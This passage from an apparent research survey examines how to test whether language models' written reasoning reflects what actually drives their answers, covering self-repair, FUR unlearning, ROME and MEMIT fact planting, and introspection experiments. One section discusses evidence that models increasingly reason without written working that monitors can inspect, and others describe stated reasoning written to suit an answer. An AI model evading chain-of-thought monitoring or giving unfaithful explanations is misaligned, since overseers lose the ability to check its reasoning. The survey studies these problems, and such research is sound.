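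### When the network makes up for the loss

When researchers switch off part of a model, other parts often compensate, which they call *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output for a different prompt, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's original answer. After they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

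Compensation could hide a reason. Suppose a fact adds 3 points to the paperclip's score, and the paperclip leads the copper coin by 1.5. Without compensation, removing the fact would put the paperclip 1.5 points behind. If compensation restores 70% of the loss, the paperclip loses only 0.9 points and stays ahead.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of selected prompts. The repair was incomplete on average, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss. A researcher therefore can't correct flip rates by assuming a fixed amount of compensation.

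*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) reports a clear case of overdetermination inside a model. In a well-known task, GPT-2 Small reads that Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads, which are separate units within the attention layers, do much of the computation. Removing all three reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

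Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They instead measure each component's effect before and after removing the main heads, and look for effects that grow. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at picking out the eight known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. It needs one extra pair of measurements per candidate instead of a search through all combinations. The same design would work for reasoning steps. A researcher could unlearn step 1, then check whether unlearning each of the other steps has a larger effect than before.

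The explanation is faithful if the facts about iron produced the answer and the pairing habit was only a backup, but not if the roles were reversed. Unlearning the facts can't distinguish these cases, because the model still answers "paperclip" in both. McGrath and colleagues suggest turning to theories of actual causality, which handle such cases partly by holding some factors fixed while changing others. Gong and colleagues did something similar when they removed the main heads and held the backups they had identified at their original outputs. The correct name's lead then fell sharply, so the main heads had been producing it. Doing the same for the magnet question would require knowing where the model stores the pairing habit.

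### Backups or brakes

More recent work questions whether backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is mostly the release of opposition that was already there. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting those neurons, the researchers turned their signal down in steps and measured how other components responded. A component that waits for a failure should stay flat and then jump. Most of them followed a straight line instead:

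E(λ) = b + γλ

E is the component's contribution to the correct verdict, b is a constant, and λ is the strength of the signal, which runs from 1 in the intact model through 0 to −1, where the signal matches the opposite verdict. A component with a negative slope γ is a *counterweight*, which contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted a component's contribution at strengths not used in the fit, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

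A counterweight cancels part of a fact's contribution rather than supplying a second reason for the answer. If it cancels 70% of that contribution, the answer depended only weakly on the fact even before the edit, and the small effect of removing the fact reflects this accurately. A true backup instead hides how much the answer had depended on the fact. Ahmad and colleagues also examined GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task and found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights. Some of the supposed backups may therefore be counterweights. However, their main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and they selected components whose vocabulary related to truth, so the share of counterweights elsewhere could be quite different.

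All of these studies disturbed components while the model was running, but FUR retrains its weights. Because retraining changes every MLP, it might suppress a backup along with the main route. However, FUR doesn't change the attention heads, and the backups in GPT-2 Small are attention heads. Repeating Gong and colleagues' measurements on models edited by FUR would be useful.

### Do larger models have more routes to an answer?

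Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have "more diverse detour reasoning paths". This would explain why unlearning real steps flipped barely more of their 70B model's answers than unlearning irrelevant ones. They didn't test the idea, but it is plausible, since a larger model has seen more facts and can probably reach the same conclusion in more ways.

The self-repair studies give little direct support to the idea that larger models have more backups. They show compensation at many sizes, but not that it grows with size. Gong and colleagues found that their method improved accounts of the responsible components in eight other models, but this too shows only that backups are widespread. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of why compression harms larger language models more, suggests the opposite, because compression should harm larger models less if they have more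 backups. But compression disturbs the whole network, while unlearning targets one fact, so a model could be fragile to one and resistant to the other.

The same study removed ten heads from a 410-million-parameter model one at a time. With each removal, the backup response grew and the opposing heads' opposition weakened, until it had almost gone by the tenth. This kind of compensation is limited because it ends once there is no opposition left to remove. That suggests a way to test the hypothesis about size. A researcher could take several sizes of one model family, give each size edits of equal efficacy, and count how many supporting facts must go before the answer changes. The original answer should start with a similar lead at every size, because a more confident model will change its answer less often even if it has only one route to it.

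### The answer that FUR examines

The discussion so far has been about what supports the model's direct answer. A reader of an explanation usually wants to know what supports the answer the model gave after writing its reasoning. FUR uses only questions where the two answers match, on the assumption that the model then used the same reasoning for both.

Matching answers don't guarantee that the model used the same reasoning for both. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3-8B got 82% of questions right when answering directly and 84% after reasoning. Two unrelated methods with those accuracies would agree on about 70% of questions, mostly because both would be right. Based on the published percentages, the model's two answers agreed on 192 of 230 questions, or 83%. Some of the extra agreement may come from shared reasoning, and some from easy questions that most methods would get right.

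So a model could choose the paperclip by association when it answers directly, but work it out from the steps when it writes them down. Unlearning the composition of steel would then leave the direct answer unchanged, even though the written answer had depended on that fact. Conversely, the direct answer could depend on the fact while the written answer follows some cue in the prompt. FUR tests only whether the stated knowledge supports the direct answer, so in both cases its result is correct for that answer but misleading about whether the model used its written steps.

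The restriction to matching answers also removes the questions on which writing out the reasoning mattered most. When reasoning corrects a wrong direct answer, the two answers differ, so FUR has to leave the question out. Going by the published percentages, the restriction excluded about a fifth of the questions across the four datasets for Llama-3-8B and about a quarter for Llama-3.2-3B. Phi-3 gained the most from reasoning on the sports questions, where its accuracy rose from 61% to 79%, and the restriction excluded 65 of those 228 questions.

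### Arithmetic and long traces

This requirement excludes almost all problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps. Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 24 paperclips and 39 loose ones, and the model finds the total by writing 17 × 24 = 408 and 408 + 39 = 447. If it can't find the total without writing these steps, its direct answer is a guess, and the question qualifies only if the guess is right.

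Even if the direct answer is correct, it is unclear what FUR should remove. "Steel is mostly iron" is a fact the model learned in training, whereas 408 is a number it worked out for this question. Unlearning the sentence containing 408 might make those digits less likely but leave the model able to multiply, so that it computes 408 again. A stronger edit might damage multiplication in general, which would change the answer without showing that this step mattered. Tutek and colleagues avoided arithmetic because they considered facts easier to unlearn.

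Reasoning models add another problem because their traces can run to tens of thousands of words. At 20 words per sentence, a trace of 20,000 words has 1,000 steps, more than half as many as all 230 ARC-Challenge chains together (1,803). FUR counts a trace as faithful if a single edit flips the answer, so if each edit had a one in 1,000 chance of flipping it by accident, 63% of such traces would count as faithful. Many of the steps are also false starts or repeated checks. A faithful trace may include ideas that the model tried and dropped, and the answer need not depend on those.

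A test for long traces would have to work with units larger than a sentence. A researcher could group sentences that express the same claim, pick out the claims that the final argument relies on, and unlearn each claim once. The researcher would also need to check the grouping, since a mistake could hide the step that mattered.

### Models that need less written reasoning

The range of questions with a meaningful direct answer is growing quickly. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report on how easily monitors can catch misbehaving models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is models' need to reason in writing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article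 about the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without written working, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested earlier.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing it out when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence for the link with text prediction.

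This makes tests of direct answers more valuable. In 2024, a small model's direct answer was often little more than a quick association, but GPT-6 Astra's can be the result of a long calculation that leaves no text to inspect. On mathematics problems that FUR once couldn't test, direct answers now often match the answers given after written steps. If a model can solve a problem without those steps, it is more likely to have written them to suit an answer it could have reached anyway, so there is more reason to check them against the weights.

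Unchanged answers are harder to interpret when a model can carry out a 40-minute calculation internally, because it can probably also rebuild a missing fact from other facts, or find another way to solve the problem, before it produces a single word. Much of what the model uses will be procedures rather than facts that fit in a sentence, and nobody has shown that unlearning one sentence can remove a procedure cleanly. The test would now be most informative on closed models like GPT-6 Astra, but outside researchers can't edit their weights, so the developers would have to run it or grant access.

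## Can a planted belief or preference show whether explanations are true?

In the tests so far, researchers start with an explanation and look for its cause in the weights. They can also work in the other direction by installing a belief or preference in a model, confirming that it changes the model's answers, and checking whether the model's explanations mention it. Because they chose the cause, they know what a faithful explanation should contain.

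Planting a fact also lets researchers predict a particular new answer, such as the copper coin for a model that now believes magnets attract copper. Damage to the model is less likely to produce that answer by accident. In the control study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, irrelevant edits flipped 22% of the 8B model's chains. If those flips had been spread evenly across the other three options of a four-option question, about 7% of chains would have moved to any particular one. Accidental flips probably go more often to the model's second choice, so the planted fact should point to an option to which the model originally gave a low probability.

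### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

Meng and colleagues used ROME (rank-one model editing) to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME changes the second matrix of an MLP, the same kind of matrix that FUR trains. It treats this matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. A researcher must supply the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "magnets", "attract" and "copper". The edit then takes three steps.

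1. Compute the key, k. The researcher puts about 50 short random texts in front of the subject, records the input to W at the last token of "magnets", and averages the results.
2. Find the value, v. A gradient search looks for a vector that makes the model complete "magnets attract" with "copper" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's general description of the subject close to the original. No weights have changed yet.
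3. Correct the matrix so that it returns v for k:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C describes how the keys in ordinary text vary together, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. The correction is called "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Of all the corrections that make W′k equal to v, this one changes the existing associations least, measured by squared error.

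Multiplying the new matrix by some other key, q, shows what else changes:

W′q − Wq = (v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Subjects whose keys resemble the key for magnets therefore receive part of the same correction. The key also depends only on the subject, so the edit changes this layer's output for "magnets" even in sentences unrelated to what magnets attract. The penalty in step 2 is meant to limit that damage.

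Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. In GPT-2 XL, the edit made the false answer more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, up from 22% before editing. When they rephrased the prompt, the figure was 96%. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answers should not have changed, the model still preferred the true answer 75% of the time, down from 78%. Ordinary fine-tuning also installed all the new facts, but it lowered the 78% to 40%. In one example, they used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and the edited model then wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, which nobody had planted. An explanation from an edited model may therefore cite other false beliefs that the researcher doesn't know about.

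ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands together. For one layer, its correction is

Δ = R Kᵀ (λE[kkᵀ] + K Kᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M − WK

The columns of K are the new keys and the columns of M are the values the layer should return, so R is the gap between the wanted and the current output. E[kkᵀ] is an average over the keys in ordinary text, and λ, typically 15,000, sets how much weight the old associations get. For a single fact, this formula gives a scaled-down version of ROME's correction, so the layer returns something between the old value and the new one. MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, it closes a sixth of the gap in layer 3, a fifth of the remainder in layer 4, and so on until layer 8 closes what is left. After 10,000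 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it did so only 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

MEMIT remains a standard choice, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent methods that locate a fact before editing it. But MEMIT works less well when edits are made one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used it to edit up to 2,000 facts in sequence in GPT-J and found that the edits increasingly affected neighbouring facts. A researcher who plants many beliefs should write them in one batch or use a fresh copy of the model for each.

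The role of the key helps explain why Tutek and colleagues could not use either method on free-form reasoning steps. "A magnet will therefore pick up the steel paperclip" has no single obvious subject, and a step such as "this makes it magnetic" doesn't name one. Their trouble with paraphrases is compatible with ROME's 96%, because that score only required the new object to become more probable than the old one in rewordings of a simple statement, which is much easier than changing how a model reasons in free text.

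### Whether a planted fact reaches what it implies

The copper test works only if the model draws the consequence of the new fact. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) asked whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs it entails and leaves unrelated ones alone. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) called the entailed changes *ripple effects* and introduced a benchmark for them, and prominent editing methods often failed to produce them. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models do worst on questions that combine the new fact with one other, and performance falls as the number of intermediate steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead considers logical generalisation the hardest category, where a model must fit the new fact into its existing chains of reasoning.

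The magnet question could fail in this way. ROME stores the new fact under "magnets", and Meng and colleagues note that their edits work in only one direction. If the model answers by looking up each object and recalling that copper is not magnetic, it may still choose the paperclip, even though it now completes "magnets attract" with "copper". That result would be little evidence of whether the model's original explanation was faithful.

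A researcher can first check whether each edit worked and discard the ones that failed. The check should use consequences that the original question doesn't involve, such as whether a recycling plant could use magnets to sort copper from glass. The closer the check is to the original question, the less the test can show. If an edit makes a model say that a magnet would stick to a copper pipe, the model will almost certainly choose the copper coin too, whatever the reason for its original answer.

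An edit can also change facts that don't logically follow from it. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examined whether ripple effects track the similarity between two facts' gradients, which is how closely the weight changes from training on each fact would align. If they do, an edit may change a fact that only resembles the edited one and miss a fact that follows from it.

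A simple method that puts the new fact in the prompt got the best results on the ripple benchmark. This is awkward for testing explanations, because the method that spreads a fact best doesn't change the weights and so can test only contextual faithfulness.

### Two models with one answer and different reasons

Planted beliefs can also serve to grade the tests of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made pairs of edited models that should give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose that model A believes Rihanna is a researcher and model B believes she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should say no. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation of A's answer, and "she is a lawyer" is an unfaithful one. A good faithfulness metric should give the first sentence a higher score when it examines A. The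 share of cases in which it does so is its *causal diagnosticity*:

D = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ F(eᵢ, A) > F(e′ᵢ, A) ]

Here F is the metric's score, eᵢ the explanation that matches A's planted belief, e′ᵢ the explanation that matches B's, and N the number of pairs. Picking one explanation at random would give a score of 0.5.

Fact checks like the Rihanna question were one of the four tasks. In the analogy task, models had to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with a country. An ordinary model can use the fact that both cities are capitals. If an edit changes the model's beliefs about capitals, it can still use the fact that both are cities in those countries. The counting task asked, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is still two if an edit makes the model believe that countertops are fruit and grapes are furniture. The fourth task used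 questions that need several facts, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. Making the model believe that Genghis Khan had seven or eleven children instead of sixteen doesn't change the answer, because Caesar had three.

Zaman and Srivastava graded seven metrics, none of which changes the weights. Four cut short, blank out, corrupt or paraphrase the written reasoning. CC-SHAP compares which input words matter to the answer and to the explanation. Simulatability checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer, and counterfactual edits check whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer. They did not include FUR. Each cell gives the score for Qwen2.5-7B, then for Gemma-2-9B.

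| Metric | Fact check | Analogy | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting reasoning short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Blanking it out | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
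| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

No metric reliably beat chance (0.5). Paraphrasing came closest. It scored above 0.5 in all eight cells, significantly so in five. On questions that need several facts, no metric did significantly better than chance. Blanking out the reasoning favoured the faithful explanation in 82% of Qwen's fact checks but in only 28% of Gemma's.

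The scores near zero overstate how poorly the metrics do. Simulatability and counterfactual edits produce coarse results, so the two explanations often tie, and the formula counts every tie as a failure. A metric that labels each explanation faithful at random with probability p would win only p(1 − p) of the comparisons, or at most 0.25. Zaman and Srivastava report that continuous versions of the other metrics score higher than yes-or-no versions, for example 0.82 against 0.01 when blanking out the reasoning in Qwen's fact checks, but ties probably account for much of that gap. Ties would also lower FUR's hard score, so ff-soft would be the fairer version to compare.

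A more serious limitation is that the main runs did not edit the weights. The researchers wrote the new facts into the prompt and left them there while the metrics altered the explanation. A model could therefore still read its planted belief in the prompt after a metric had blanked out the reasoning that mentioned it. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves. When Qwen wrote its own for the analogy and counting tasks, it often failed to mention the planted facts.

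Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, leaving out the questions that need several facts because they did not fit its format. On each task, the metrics' scores with MEMIT correlated at 0.90 or more with their scores with prompt edits, and Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method makes little difference. But simulatability and counterfactual edits scored close to zero under both methods, which inflates the correlation. Without those two metrics, the published scores correlate at 0.89 on analogies, 0.15 on counting and −0.37 on fact checks. Blanking out the reasoning was the best metric on Qwen's fact checks with prompt edits, but its score fell from 0.82 to 0.46 with MEMIT. The main results are therefore a poor guide to how these metrics would perform on beliefs in the weights.

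The edits largely failed on analogies, the one task on which the two methods agreed. The researchers checked the edits by comparing how predictable the two explanations were to each model, since the faithful one should be more predictable. It nearly always was on fact checks, but on analogies it was more predictable less than half the time, probably because the planted capitals conflicted with very familiar facts. Many of the "faithful" labels for analogies may therefore be wrong, so neither CC-SHAP's 0.94 on Gemma nor its 0.32 on Qwen can be relied on.

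Zaman and Srivastava later used FUR in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, but nobody seems to have graded FUR this way. Doing so would require planting the beliefs in the weights, since FUR can't unlearn a fact that exists only in the prompt. The researcher would take model A, unlearn "Rihanna is a researcher" in one copy and "Rihanna is a lawyer" in another, and check which edit weakened the answer "no" more.

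### Preferences that no training text states

A planted cause doesn't have to be a fact. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini numerical preferences and asked the models to report them. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a single kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute received a random weight from −100 to 100, and the decision-maker always chose the option with the higher total

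U = Σᵢ wᵢ · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the option's rescaled value on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight. The models trained on 50 example choices per decision-maker, 5,000 in all, and never saw the weights.

The researchers then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices. These correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the planting had mostly worked. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed every attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because 50 choices give a noisy estimate of five weights.

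Guessing cannot explain much of this. The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and common sense about condos would not have helped. Training might have left some of the models' ordinary preferences in place, which would have made guessing easier, so the researchers also asked the original models, without this training. Those reports correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The models also could not have inferred their preferences from their own choices, because choices and reports never appeared in the same conversation.

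A second round of training, on examples of accurate reports, raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for decision-makers whose reports were not among the examples. It also helped with preferences that nobody had planted, raising the correlation for 100 new decision-makers from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in its field, but they don't think it establishes introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices may have stored a description of Macbeth's tastes alongside the rule that produces the choices. The model could then report the description without using the rule, a possibility Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. Singh and colleagues add that an outsider who can sample the model's choices can estimate the weights behind them, as the researchers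 did, so the model's knowledge is private only relative to someone who sees a single conversation.

Similar doubts apply to broader tendencies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained to make risky choices then called themselves risk-seeking, even when the training was limited to a single steering vector. The paper takes this as a sign of an introspective mechanism. But one vector could also make both the choices and the self-descriptions more risk-seeking without either influencing the other.

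In the magnet example, this would be a model that correctly says it relied on the composition of steel, because it has learned to say so. It would give the same report even if a researcher removed that reason. Correlations between reports and choices can't rule this out, so Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) look inside the models in their replication, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They distinguish a report's accuracy from its *grounding*, which is whether the process it describes caused the report.

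They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the same kind of choices. All five learned the preferences well, but only the largest began to report them accurately, and the reports of the 4B and 8B models correlated negatively with their choices. The researchers can't explain the negative correlations. In a more carefully tuned run of the 32B model, accurate reports appeared long after accurate choices:

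| Training steps | Choices match planted weights | Reports match actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Two Gemma-4 models gave partly similar results. Only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, became highly accurate, but it did so without the delay.

Low-rank adaptation kept everything the models had learned in small added matrices, so the researchers could delete it layer by layer. At step 3,000, the layers where deletions affected choices and reports were five or six layers earlier in the network than at step 1,000. The preferences had apparently moved to where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could use them. To test this, the researchers took the 14B model, which had not reported accurately when they trained all 40 layers, and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Its reports became markedly more accurate. This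 is good evidence that where a model stores a cause of its choices affects whether it can report that cause.

They then trained 32 pairs of models, each on one new decision-maker. Each pair started from the two checkpoints in the table, so one model reported accurately and the other did not. They scored how much each part of the new training contributed to choices and to reports. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. As a causal check, they switched on only the matrices that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share of the effect.

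These results support a shared cause, at least on average. But all 32 accurate models came from one checkpoint and all 32 inaccurate ones from another, so any other difference between the checkpoints could have contributed. The similarity scores also overlap too much to judge a single model by its score. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe.

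### Explanations as a guide to false beliefs

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, combine erasing with planting to correct mistakes. When a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it for the missing fact that would link the question to its answer. They then make the model unlearn that fact, and they strengthen the fact it supplies when given the correct answer instead.

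In one example, OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, was asked which animal has the best camouflage in the Sahara and chose the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, over the horned viper. The missing fact it supplied was that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the Sahara's sand. An alternative method that searches for influential training passages found only a remark that deserts contain little food.

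To find such a belief b for a question x and an answer y, Niwa and colleagues search for the text that maximises

P(b | x) · P(y | x, b)

The first factor favours a belief that the model would plausibly write after the question, and the second favours one that makes the answer likely. The training then changes the weights to maximise

E[L(wrong answer, false belief)] − λ · E[L(right answer, true belief)]

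L is the loss, which is high when the model finds a text improbable, and λ was 0.5.

They tried this on three models of about 7 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Accuracy on unseen questions rose in all nine combinations, by 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points. When they suppressed the wrong answers and strengthened the right ones but left out the beliefs, accuracy on these questions fell in all nine. Suppressing the influential training passages rarely helped. The full method raised accuracy from zero to between 87% and 94% on the training questions the models had originally got wrong.

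The experiment doesn't establish that the explanations had identified the beliefs behind the errors, because the loss contains the wrong answer as well as the false belief. Training would make OLMo less likely to answer "gyrfalcon" even if the sentence about the Middle East had played no part in its choice. The gains on unseen questions are better evidence that the beliefs matter, but they could come from strengthening correct answers together with good explanations, which is a familiar way to improve a model. Replacing the false beliefs with irrelevant sentences, as in the control edits for FUR, would show how much suppressing the beliefs contributes.

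The search also selects beliefs that make the wrong answer likely when added to the prompt, so it may find a good argument for the gyrfalcon rather than the model's reason for choosing it. Only 20% to 32% of the text in the false beliefs matched the models' original training data. Niwa and colleagues infer that the models had formed new beliefs by combining pieces of information. But the models may equally have made up these sentences on the spot to fill the gap, which would be "explaining" in Bao and colleagues' sense.

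### Planted causes and learned ones

Planting is most useful if a planted cause behaves like one the model acquired in its original training, but there are several reasons to doubt that it does. The birthdays that Deeb and Roger planted by fine-tuning were much easier to unlearn than ordinary facts, and edited models can show the surface compliance that Gu and colleagues found. A planted fact can also leave a distinctive trace in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of ROME's correction can reveal which layer someone edited. A fact from ordinary training probably leaves no such trace, since it shares its weights with many others.

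Planted preferences lack the text that normally surrounds a belief. A model learns that steel is mostly iron from thousands of passages that also say why this matters, including some that use it to explain magnetism, so it can learn the explanation directly from text. Plunkett and colleagues' models learned random preference weights only from example choices. This made the weights useful for ruling out guesswork but unlike most of what a model explains. Singh and colleagues also point out that training can create an ability for the task at hand, so it may reveal little about what a model could do before.

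The improvement on preferences that nobody had planted is the best evidence that the results generalize. But even there, common sense could have shaped both the choices and the reports, and the extra training might only have taught the models how to express preferences as numbers. In the replication, the same model's reports of the same planted preferences scored 0.25 or 0.83 for accuracy, depending on how long it had trained. When Atkinson and colleagues let the model reason before reporting, most of the early drop in accuracy disappeared, perhaps because the model could work through imagined choices. A single experiment with planted preferences therefore can't establish how accurate a model's explanations are in general.

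Planting beliefs could, however, help measure how often FUR misses a real cause. A researcher could plant 100 beliefs, each in a fresh copy of a model and each strong enough to change a direct answer. They could then unlearn every belief with FUR and count how many answers change back. If 60 did, FUR would have missed 40% of the known causes. The miss rate for beliefs from ordinary training is probably higher, because those seem harder to remove.

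## What do ablation and steering add to the test?

FUR trains a new copy of the model for every reasoning step, and the side effects of that training are hard to tell apart from the effects of losing the reason. Ablation and steering avoid retraining because they remove or strengthen a concept while the model answers. Some of these interventions are exactly equivalent to a weight edit, so they can test parametric faithfulness as FUR does.

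Ablation and steering target directions, though, which usually represent concepts, such as iron. A reasoning step states a fact, such as "steel is mostly iron". Removing the iron direction would affect two of the three steps in the magnet explanation, along with all the model's other knowledge about iron.

### When an activation edit is also a weight edit

Let r be a vector of length 1 that represents a concept. The residual stream h contains rᵀh units of that concept, and removing them gives

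h′ = h − r(rᵀh) = (I − rrᵀ)h

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The stream is a sum of contributions, so removing r from the total is the same as removing it from each contribution. A contribution has the form Wz, where z is a vector computed inside the layer and W is the matrix that writes to the stream. Since

(I − rrᵀ)(Wz) = ((I − rrᵀ)W)z

a researcher can replace W with (I − rrᵀ)W once and leave the activations alone. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, list the matrices that typically need this change: the token embeddings, the output matrix of each attention part and the second matrix of each MLP. If a layer also adds a constant vector b, called a bias, b becomes (I − rrᵀ)b.

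For example, suppose the stream has only two numbers and r = (0.6, 0.8). The embedding writes (2, 1), and one layer then adds Wz, where z = (1, 1) and W has the rows (1, 2) and (1, −2). In a real model, removing r from the layer's input would change z, but the change would be the same under both methods, so the example keeps z fixed.

| Contribution | Before | Units of r | After removing r |
|---|---|---|---|
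| Embedding | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Layer | (3, −1) | 1 | (2.4, −1.8) |
| Total | (5, 0) | 3 | (3.2, −2.4) |

The edited matrix has the rows (0.16, 2.24) and (−0.12, −1.68), and multiplying it by z gives (2.4, −1.8), as in the table. If the researcher forgets to edit the embedding as well, the 2 units of r that it adds stay in the stream.

The weight edit matches the activation edit exactly only if the activation edit removes r after every addition to the stream, for every token. Removing r at only one layer or one token has no equivalent weight edit, because a weight edit acts on every token of every prompt. The match also fails in models such as Gemma 2, which rescale a layer's output before adding it to the stream. The two edits also differ when they remove only part of r. Halving the stream's r component after each of ten additions leaves about a thousandth of the r component that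 the embedding added, whereas halving it in every matrix leaves half.

Steering usually adds a fixed vector v to a model's activations, which is exactly the same as adding v to a bias. If the model lacks that bias, a researcher can add one. Glass and colleagues write that such an offset cannot be absorbed into the weights, but this is true only of the weight matrices.

*Activation patching*, which copies an internal state from one run into another, has no equivalent among the fixed weight edits described above. If the state is (1, 4) in the other run and (5, 0) in this one, patching amounts to adding (−4, 4). For a prompt that produces (2, 2), it amounts to adding (−1, 2). The required change depends on the prompt, whereas the weight edits are, as *WAQS* (2026) puts it, static and input-independent.

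FUR's edits can also be written as changes to activations. FUR changes the second MLP matrix from W to W + ΔW, which adds (ΔW)z to the residual stream, where z is the matrix's input. Because z differs between tokens, each token is steered by a different vector. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, found the same term when they compared small weight changes with small activation changes. Steering can reproduce this term after the MLP but not before it. When they trained shifts at the output of whole layers, accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average.

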